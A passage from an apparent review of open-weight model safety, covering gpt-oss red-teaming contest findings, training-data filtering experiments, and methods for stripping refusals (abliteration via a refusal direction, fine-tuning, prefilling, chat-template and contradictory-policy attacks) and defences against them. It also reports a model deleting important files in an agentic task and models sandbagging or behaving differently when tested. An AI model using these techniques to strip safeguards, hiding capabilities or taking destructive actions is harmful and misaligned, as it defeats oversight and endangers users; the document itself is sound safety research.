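| Reasoning adapted from a harmless request | 28.4% for an older attack | 55.3% | Raw input |
| Contradictory policies in the request | 20.0% for rewording alone | 44.4% | Ordinary message |
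| Model repeats itself without end | None | 81% | Control of how tokens are picked |

The first two rows are based on 30 requests, so 6.7% means two harmful answers. The baseline in the third row is the older attack, which Lin and colleagues had to reconstruct from a blog post. It scored 3.3% in their first experiment but 28.4% in this one, so it is hard to tell how much the new attack improved on it.

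The fourth row is more convincing. The paper's summary reports an increase from 3.3%, the rate for unmodified requests, to 44.4%, but rewording alone accounts for about 17 points of that. The contradictory policies add about 24 more, which is still a large effect. It suggests that the model handles contradictory rules poorly, a weakness OpenAI had also measured in its tests of conflicting messages.

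Lin and colleagues also found dangerous behaviour after a harmless request. They asked the model, working as an agent, to try its best to delete 90% of ten files without deleting the important ones. Three of the files were important, so no agent could meet both conditions. The model deleted important files in 70% of runs on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on how the files were named. A careful assistant would have stopped at seven files or asked the user what to do. The problem disappeared when the request was to delete "most" of the files. In another test, they split a destructive task into innocent-looking steps separated by unrelated requests, and the model completed it in 8 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

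### Suspected tests

Some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The contest listed this as a topic of interest, along with sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during an evaluation. Durner, a contestant, received an honourable mention for work on both, and the jury called it "particularly interesting". He also reported that the model did not reliably follow the order of authority among instructions.

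His finding is harder to use than the others because it casts doubt on the measurements. If gpt-oss-20b is more cautious when a prompt looks like a test, its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests will overstate how often it refuses in everyday use. If it hides a capability, its score on a test of dangerous knowledge will be too low. Testers can search the visible reasoning for remarks about being evaluated, but a model may react to a test without writing anything about it.

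### What a hosted service can withhold

A company that hosts gpt-oss can accept only ordinary messages and apply the chat template itself. Customers then can't remove the template or write directly into the model's reasoning, which rules out the first three attacks in the table as Lin and colleagues carried them out. The endless repetition appeared when the software always picked the most probable token, and the company can change that setting too.

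Attackers can send contradictory policies and forged reasoning in an ordinary message, so hosts need another defence against them. Some hosts may not be restricting access to the template much anyway. When Chen and colleagues tried their simplest template attack on copies of gpt-oss run by online services, it succeeded 57% to 70% of the time against the smaller model and 88% to 96% against the larger one.

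### Testing after the release

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, Weedon (2025), a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders to test the model. She objected that a search for new vulnerabilities overlooks known harms, such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. She also asked how the findings would affect OpenAI's decisions, and warned that without an answer the exercise might be "accountability theater".

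The contest could not have affected the decision to release gpt-oss, because the weights were public before any contestant started and judging was due to finish more than a month later. OpenAI relied on tests it had already done to make that decision.

Outsiders, however, can go on examining an open-weight model long after a contest ends. Ye and colleagues needed the model's internal activations for their classifier, and they were still working on the problem after the prizes were awarded. Chen and colleagues later tried two of their attacks on closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks still worked, though the answers were less harmful. The developers of those models can use these results to train better ones, and companies that host gpt-oss can add defences.

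This is a good argument for a contest, but the objection about timing remains. OpenAI could have given a smaller group of outsiders the weights under an agreement a few weeks earlier and still held the public contest. The UK AI Security Institute similarly advises auditing a model with full access before an open release. A smaller group would have missed some of what 600 teams found, but OpenAI could have acted on the group's findings before anyone downloaded the model.

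## Filtering hazardous material from training data

If data filtering works, the model never learns the dangerous material, so someone who downloads the weights gains little by deleting the system message and training away the refusals. In one set of experiments, a strict filter kept out most of one kind of biological knowledge. OpenAI cut gpt-oss's biology data less drastically and found no clear effect.

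### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing only requires teaching it to answer. The training examples do not need to contain dangerous facts, because the model already has them. If the model never learned those facts, an attacker has to supply text that contains them and train the model enough to retain them. The work therefore grows with the amount of missing knowledge, whereas removing refusals takes about the same effort however much dangerous knowledge the model has. An attacker who understands a subject well enough to assemble the text also has less need of the model's help.

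Developers have a reason to filter hazardous material out of training data rather than try to remove the knowledge later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

This reasoning assumes that the filter keeps the knowledge out, which is difficult. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this as a reason to worry about short passages in otherwise harmless documents. A capable model might also infer a missing fact from related science that the filter left in.

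### A keyword list, then a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers tried to keep models from learning advanced biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They used published research on subjects such as virology as a stand-in for truly dangerous material.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the risky subjects and discard terms with little bearing on biological risk. They kept a term only if the 15,000 papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled collection of biology papers. A simple program searches every training document for the terms, and documents containing fewer than two of them go straight into the training data.

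The second stage is a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that each flagged document contains the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents and set it to remove any document it rated above roughly 1%.

O'Brien and colleagues used both stages to filter the data for annealing, a short final phase of pretraining on better-quality text. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of the documents. The classifier removed just over half of those, or 4.96% of all the documents, and returned the rest to the training data. With the classifier's threshold at 50% instead of 1%, the filter removed only about 2.02% of all the documents.

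The classifier is needed because the blocklist flags too much. On a test set of papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier also makes mistakes. A random sample of the documents it removed included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a forum question about protecting C# code from being copied.

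Running both stages on all the training data took 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. About half of that went to generating extra examples for the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once.

### What the filtered models had not learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion for annealing. One version used unfiltered data. For the version with the strict filter, they removed everything the blocklist flagged. For the version with the lighter filter, they did the same in pretraining but used a classifier to restore some flagged documents during annealing. Because the models were otherwise alike, the filter is the likely cause of any large difference between them.

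To measure biological knowledge, the researchers started from WMDP-Bio, a published test of 1,273 questions with four options each. The test is seriously flawed because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers showed three other language models the options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right, leaving 868. They also prepared a second test, in which a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and picks the most probable one, so the model is never shown the options side by side.

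| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Lighter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown (868 questions) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options not shown (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

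Both filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the second biology test, but on the first they lost only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may not reflect knowledge, since the cleaning removed only the questions that all three models had guessed. To check whether the filtered models were simply unused to multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the lighter-filter model on nearly 99,000 such questions from other subjects. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

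The general scores barely changed, apart from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA with the lighter filter. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a story, and removing virology papers is unlikely to improve that. The gain suggests that scores can shift by several points for incidental reasons, so the strict filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU may not mean much either.

The unfiltered model was rather weak, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a competitive model. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scored higher on the first biology test, at 64.6%.

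### The fine-tuning attack

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. They fine-tuned each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, making two passes through 24,453 papers on the risky subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as methods applied to a finished model, such as circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles that taught no relevant biology, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. This fits the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge that almost any further training can uncover, whereas filtered models have little of that knowledge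 in the first place.

The choice of papers favoured the attackers because the collection included the papers that experts had used to write the test questions. It also favoured the defence because the blocklist came from the same collection, whereas in practice a developer wouldn't know in advance which papers an attacker would care about.

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which are cheap to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not a lot, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover subjects besides biology, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. The argument is plausible for an individual working alone but weaker for a state laboratory, which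 may already have the material. It also no longer holds once someone publishes a suitable dataset or a retrained copy of the model, because later attackers can download either.

### Other researchers found much weaker protection

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a far less encouraging result. They trained models with up to about one billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical text, another harmless stand-in for hazardous material. Fine-tuning the largest model on just 100,000 tokens of medical papers undid the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had used about 3,000 times as many tokens.

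Scale explains part of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on roughly 20 billion tokens, so 100,000 tokens was about 0.0005% of its original training. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used the equivalent of about 0.055% of its model's original training, which is still around a hundred times larger as a share.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted the filter as undone when the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model can improve at this by learning the papers' layout and vocabulary, without learning enough medicine to answer a question. O'Brien and colleagues tested for specific answers, which are harder to learn from a small amount of text. Neither measure is wrong, but the number of tokens needed to undo a filter means little unless the reader knows what score counted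 as undoing it.

Rathi and Radford also filtered medical text and measured text prediction, and they found a similarly small advantage from removing whole documents. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing an unlearning method, which tries to erase a subject after training. Removing individual tokens worked much better, and undoing it took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the unlearning method. Their classifier marks the medical words and phrases in a document, and a blank marker replaces each one during training, so the model can still learn from the rest of the document.

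Filtering may not make larger models safer than smaller ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models. Their largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. (This factor is probably an extrapolation, since their largest model used only about 900 times the computing power of their smallest.) But an attacker could undo the filter in a larger model by repeating a smaller fraction of its original training. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the absolute amount also fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens for the smallest model to 100,000 for the largest.

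Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the protection last longer by training against the filtered material. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. This raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo the protection about twentyfold, from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, with little effect on general text prediction. An attacker would still need only about 0.01% as much text as the original training used.

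### When the attacker supplies the text

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts it never learned in training if a user pastes a paper containing them into the conversation or the model finds one with a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models and models with circuit breaking on 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the relevant abstract. The models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even then, because the method interferes with how the model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from.

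Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. Filtering alone was weaker than circuit breaking against prompts containing 16 worked examples, and models with both defences resisted such prompts better than models with filtering alone. They also held up better when an attacker manipulated their internal activations. But no model, even with both defences, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the text, which anyone with the weights and the right papers can do.

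How much this matters depends on how the attacker uses the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is reasonable if the attacker only wants a fact stated in the paper, but less convincing if the attacker is a novice who can't follow the paper and needs someone to explain it, combine it with other papers and answer questions about it. The questions in their test could each be answered from a single abstract, so the test didn't measure that kind of help.

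The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would miss and one that was partly nonsensical, and added the results to the annealing data. On one test, the false documents seemed to slow the fine-tuning attack slightly. On the others they didn't help, and they often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. The falsehoods also didn't form a consistent set of beliefs, because the language model had rewritten each paper separately. Better-planned false documents might work.

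### OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss and also cut several of the model's biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cuts had an effect, the researchers compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models score about the same on general science and mathematics tests, so o4-mini should have done better on biology if the cuts had worked. The researchers gave o4-mini the same training against refusing as gpt-oss so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The two models did about equally well on biology.

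| | *Deep Ignorance* | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology text removed | In the strict version, every document with at least two listed terms | Whatever GPT-4o's filters caught, plus about half of several datasets |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | About 120 billion parameters |
| Training data | 550 billion tokens | Trillions of tokens |
| Compared with | The same model without the filter | o4-mini, a separate model |
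| Biology tests | Specialist multiple-choice questions | Several biology benchmarks |
| Result | At or nearer to guessing | About level with o4-mini |

The difference in strictness alone could explain the contrast. Suppose a fact appears in 40 documents. Halving the documents leaves about 20, which may be plenty to learn it from, while a blocklist that catches 98% of them leaves fewer than one on average. Halving is likely to remove only the rarest facts, and it would have removed none if OpenAI had shown the model each document twice instead of a planned four times.

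The effect of scale is harder to assess. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a given filter reduces a larger model's ability in the filtered subject more, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. But gpt-oss was trained on far more text than any of the experimental models, so more stray mentions of hazardous material could have got past the filters. It can also reason at length, so it may be better at filling gaps in its knowledge. None of these experiments tested a strict filter on a model anywhere near the size of gpt-oss.

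The tests also differ. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* mostly call for specialist facts, and a missing fact leads directly to a wrong answer. Some of OpenAI's biology tests involve finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and explaining why an experiment went wrong. A model with a good general knowledge of biology and strong reasoning can do fairly well on these without having read much hazardous text.

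Wallace and colleagues draw two conclusions. The first is that filtering before training "did not lead to easy wins". This is a fair conclusion about halving some biology datasets, but it goes too far as a claim about filtering in general. Even for the halved datasets, a comparison between two separate models could miss a modest effect, because OpenAI may have trained o4-mini differently in ways that happened to cancel it out. The researchers identify the halved datasets as the difference between the two models, so the comparison can't show what GPT-4o's filters achieved. OpenAI also hasn't published how much text those filters removed, an omission O'Brien and colleagues found to be common among developers.

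The second, more hopeful conclusion is that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss further on biology text. If twice as much of this text made no visible difference to o4-mini, adding the missing half to gpt-oss might make none either. That seems likely for ordinary biology, but an attacker would look for the specific material that the filters were meant to catch, and the comparison didn't involve adding any. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss did raise its scores on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it practiced chosen tasks with a web browser.

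Even if the second conclusion is correct, it is not very reassuring. Extra biology text may be of little use to an attacker because gpt-oss already contains most of the information in that text.

### Which harms a filter can reach

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small, recognisable part of the training data. Advanced virology is a good example because mostly specialists write about it, using terms that rarely appear elsewhere.

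Viral proteins are similarly easy to pick out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering them from the training data of models that learn protein sequences instead of text. The filtering made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins, and this decline was greater in the larger models. It did not harm the models' performance on other proteins.

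Medicine is a broader target, and filtering it does more harm to the model's other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their training text to suppress it. At the largest model size, filtering made the model worse at predicting the right answers to medical questions, and about a third as much worse on biology questions. A developer might accept this for a dangerous subject, but probably not for one that many customers ask about.

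Filtering is even harder for coding. The program a thief uses to find unprotected computers on a network can be almost identical to the one an administrator uses to check for them. A filter could remove write-ups of particular attacks, but much of the skill needed to carry them out comes from ordinary programming text, which OpenAI emphasised in gpt-oss's training data. Removing enough of that text to prevent misuse would ruin the model for legitimate programmers.

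Filtering toxic text raises a different problem, because a model doesn't need specialist knowledge to insult someone. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from an earlier study by Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

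O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation based on the difference between knowledge and propensity. A filter can remove a fact that appears in few documents. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, requires no particular fact, and a model can pick it up from a few examples or piece it together from ordinary language. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits both their biology results and the toxicity results.

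The same reasoning suggests that filtering would do little to limit a model's ability to persuade. A fraudster's letter appeals to sympathy and urgency much as a charity's does, and a model can learn those appeals from advertisements, speeches and novels. Removing scam manuals might keep the model from learning some specialised tricks, but it would still know how to write a moving letter. None of the experiments described here tested this.

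### Refusals from a filtered model

Removing harmful data can also make a model harder to control afterwards. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly. For example, a model trained on few insults may fail to recognise a request for one.

They tested whether the same thing happens with medicine by training chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed learned this badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

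Rathi and Radford think a model can easily separate medicine from other subjects when medical words are unfamiliar to it. Toxic text is different because it mostly uses common words in objectionable ways. Even within medicine, the filtered models had trouble distinguishing branches such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer whose filter removed text about both dangerous viruses and flu vaccines might therefore have difficulty getting the model to refuse questions about the viruses but answer questions about the vaccines.

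O'Brien and colleagues didn't give their models chat training, so *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show how well a strictly filtered model would learn to refuse questions about biological weapons.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of filtering because a filtered model may agree to a request and then give a useless answer. One of Rathi and Radford's models, asked about dry lips, suggested cancer and heart disease as causes. A red-teamer needs a grader who knows the subject to check whether the answers are correct. The red-teamer should also repeat the test with relevant papers in the prompt, since an attacker can easily supply them.

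## Removing refusals from released weights, and training meant to prevent it

A model whose training data wasn't strictly filtered learns most of the hazardous knowledge in that data, so refusal training becomes the main safeguard inside its weights. People with little expertise can now remove that safeguard in minutes. Several research groups have trained models to resist removal, but each method that outsiders have examined closely has failed against at least one fairly simple attack.

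### Why refusals come off easily

Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge intact. A model trained to refuse a question about breaking into a house must still retain information about how locks work so that it can help a locksmith.

In many chat models, this change in behaviour depends largely on one simple feature of the model's internal activations. As a model reads a request, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list at every stage of processing. Such a list can be treated as a point in space, and a consistent difference between two groups of points as a direction. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction connected with refusal by running each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests:

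refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The researchers tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Erasing the direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer of them and often give harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

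Erasing a direction from a model might reduce refusals only because it damages the model. The yoga refusal matters because damage wouldn't explain why adding the same direction makes the model refuse more.

Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as erasing the refusal direction each time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues tested this edit with and without system messages. With the default system message, it raised the share of harmful answers from the three Qwen models from 7–10% to more than 75%.

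The edit did little harm to the models' other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on general tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that these scores fell because some of the test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model might otherwise hesitate to discuss.

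The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and nobody has established what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, which then leads to refusal. They also warn that the finding may not hold for larger or newer models. The direction does seem to explain at least one jailbreak, in which a string of apparent nonsense known to defeat refusals is appended to a prompt. The string suppressed the direction while random text of the same length did not, but they tested only one such string, on the smallest Qwen model.

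Editing a 70-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $5 in computing power and required no examples of harmful answers. People now call the technique abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

### Early results from fine-tuning

Before abliteration, people removed refusals mainly by fine-tuning, which was already cheap. Toh and Jain (2026), who argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, summarise the early experiments in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. In 2023 Yang and colleagues undid safety training with about 100 examples. Lermen and colleagues did the same to the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, fine-tuning at that price cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to roughly 1%.

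Closed models were vulnerable too if the company sold fine-tuning as a service. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless. The effect has persisted in later work. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) cite a paper from this year that, according to its title, found 1,000 benign examples to be enough. A possible reason is that polite, useful answers contain no refusals, so a model trained on them learns to always help. A travel company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its booking conversations could therefore unintentionally make the model less safe. The company should repeat its refusal tests after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds unrelated to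 safety.

### Altered models in 2026

Financial Times reporters used a free program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to an article that The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions on subjects that the original had refused to discuss. The article gives no success rate, but the demonstration shows that non-specialists can carry out the whole process.

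The program's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the previous year, and that those models had received 13 million downloads. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release. Of these figures, the download count is the hardest to interpret, because one person can download the same model many times and automated systems download models too.

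NPR separately counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024, in a report that WXXI News carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, put the number at more than 6,500 in July 2026. These counts rely on uploaders' labels, and many entries are probably compressed copies or minor variants of the same few originals. Still, labelling alone can't easily explain a tenfold increase in about two years.

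Two of the 27 models in the *Guardrails Under Test* benchmark had been deliberately stripped of their refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The models with intact refusals did not do very well either. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, although the testers used no jailbreaks and asked each question once. For some requests, then, removing refusals gives a user little that the original model would have withheld. *Guardrails Under Test* also warns that models modified this way can perform worse than the originals, so a compliance rate of 100% doesn't mean that every answer would work.

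Evidence about how people use altered models is mostly anecdotal, since the models run on private computers. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model, and that a cybercrime forum user recommended Weidmann's tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. It also describes legitimate uses, such as simulating terrorist plots for law enforcement and testing computer security. Weidmann objects to a few large companies deciding what a model may discuss. His argument has some force for subjects such as politics or sex, on which reasonable people want different rules, but it is much weaker for instructions that could help someone kill many people.

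Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Developers have known about it for at least two years, and several research groups have tried to solve it.

### Circuit breaking

A refusal depends mostly on the first few words of an answer, so an attacker who gets the model past them can usually obtain the rest. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to interrupt the harmful answer itself, whatever method the attacker used to elicit it.

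The training used two collections of text, one harmful and one harmless, and an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. On harmful text, it penalised the model for activations that pointed in the same direction as the copy's. The penalty disappeared once the two sets of activations were at right angles, which means roughly that they had nothing in common. On harmless text, it penalised any difference from the copy. A model trained this way tends to produce gibberish or a refusal soon after it starts a harmful answer.

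The researchers left the requests out of the harmful training text and kept only the answers. Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so including them could have triggered a refusal before the model's activations became harmful.

Circuit breaking reduced Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine kinds of attack and plain requests with no attack. The success rate of prefilling, in which attackers write the beginning of the model's answer, fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score for conversation barely changed. These are impressive results for a hosted model, whose users can only send text.

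These results are less reassuring for a model that anyone can download. One of the nine attacks changed the numbers into which the model converts its input, instead of the text itself. Zou and colleagues reported a 9.6% success rate for this attack and called it unrealistically strong. Schwinn (2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*) reached 100% with a few simple changes to the attack, but cautions that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks. For open-weight models, though, the attack is realistic enough, because anyone who has the weights can change those numbers.

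Fine-tuning also defeats circuit breaking, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breaking and fine-tuned it in five ways. Harmful requests then succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3 after the same fine-tuning. Several of the researchers, including Zou and Phan, had also worked on the original circuit-breaking paper, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the poor result.

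### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to behave well anyway. The attacks are usually prompts, and the model may learn to resist those prompts without learning to resist others.

At each step, latent adversarial training searches for a small change to a model's activations that would push the model towards a harmful answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. Sheshadri and colleagues applied a version of this to language models in 2024. Many differently worded jailbreaks may disturb the activations in similar ways, so a model that can withstand the disturbance might also withstand jailbreaks it wasn't trained on.

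The method is limited for open-weight models because the disturbances used in training have to be fairly small, while someone who holds the weights can make permanent changes of any size. Training can't use much larger disturbances because a large enough one would make any model misbehave.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues designed a defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) specifically for open weights. During training, a program repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less.

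In slightly simplified notation, the training looks for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

*a* × average of *H*(attack(θ)) + *b* × *R*(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and *H* is large if the attacked model is dangerous. *R* is large if the model, before any attack, has become worse at predicting harmless text or its activations have drifted from the original ones. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1. Without *R*, training could succeed by ruining the model, because a model that produces only noise is safe.

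Each simulated attack had 64 steps of fine-tuning. Working out exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the model after those steps takes too much computing power. The program therefore calculates the best adjustment for the attacked copy and applies it to the original, an approximation that works reasonably well.

The researchers also had to choose *H* carefully. An earlier method rewarded the defender for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When they tried this, the model learned to produce enormous errors during the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked better. The attacked model spread its predictions widely over the possible next tokens, and the simulated attacks failed throughout.

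TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, before and after as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other defence after attacks | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
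| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR did far better than the other defences, which lost most of their effect, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points on average (last column). Many users would notice a drop that large, and few would accept it when they could download a competing model without TAR.

The scores after the attacks are averages, but a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small part of the model, and against some attacks with unusual learning rates (the size of each training step). They had included few such attacks in TAR's training and expect that adding more would help.

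TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR (the paper's text says 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. This small improvement came with a considerable drop in the model's conversation score, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Simple attacks on tamper-resistant models

TAR is designed to withstand attackers who fine-tune the model. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues pointed out that attackers may not need to fine-tune, because a model trained to resist it may still contain the hazardous knowledge. They tried to extract that knowledge with abliteration and prefilling, neither of which involves training.

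The researchers trained two defences, TAR and the newer SEAM, into Llama 3.1 8B and tested them with three published sets of harmful requests. SEAM arranges the weights so that any fine-tuning step towards harmful answers also worsens performance on ordinary tasks. An attacker who persists should end up with a model that is no longer useful. The table gives attack success rates before and after abliteration, as judged by an automated classifier.

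| Requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection because abliteration involves no fine-tuning and so never triggered SEAM's trap. Prefilling was much weaker on these models, raising success rates by at most about nine points.

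TAR held up better, but its results are hard to interpret. Even without an attack, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests, about four times the rate of the model without an added defence. Another table in the same paper gives higher rates for TAR after what should be the same attack, 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. If the higher figures are right, TAR's advantage on HarmBench is fairly small.

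TAR also weakened the model, which scored 47.4% on the academic test MMLU, compared with 68.0% without an added defence and 63.0% with SEAM. Some requests may have failed against TAR because the model could no longer write a good answer. TAR was much less effective on a small Gemma 3 model, where abliteration succeeded 76% of the time on BeaverTails.

For each request, Kuo and colleagues tested 96 variants of the edit and counted a success if any of them worked. When they chose a single variant in advance, the success rates were often much lower, for example 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR on BeaverTails. With ten chosen variants, they recovered on average about 85% of the success rate they got with all 96. Someone with the weights can easily keep ten edited copies, but they also have to recognise which of the ten answers is correct, and a novice might not be able to.

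Kuo and colleagues trained their own version of TAR with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas the original used 64. A version trained against longer attacks might have done better, but its training still wouldn't have included abliteration.

### Adding abliteration to the training

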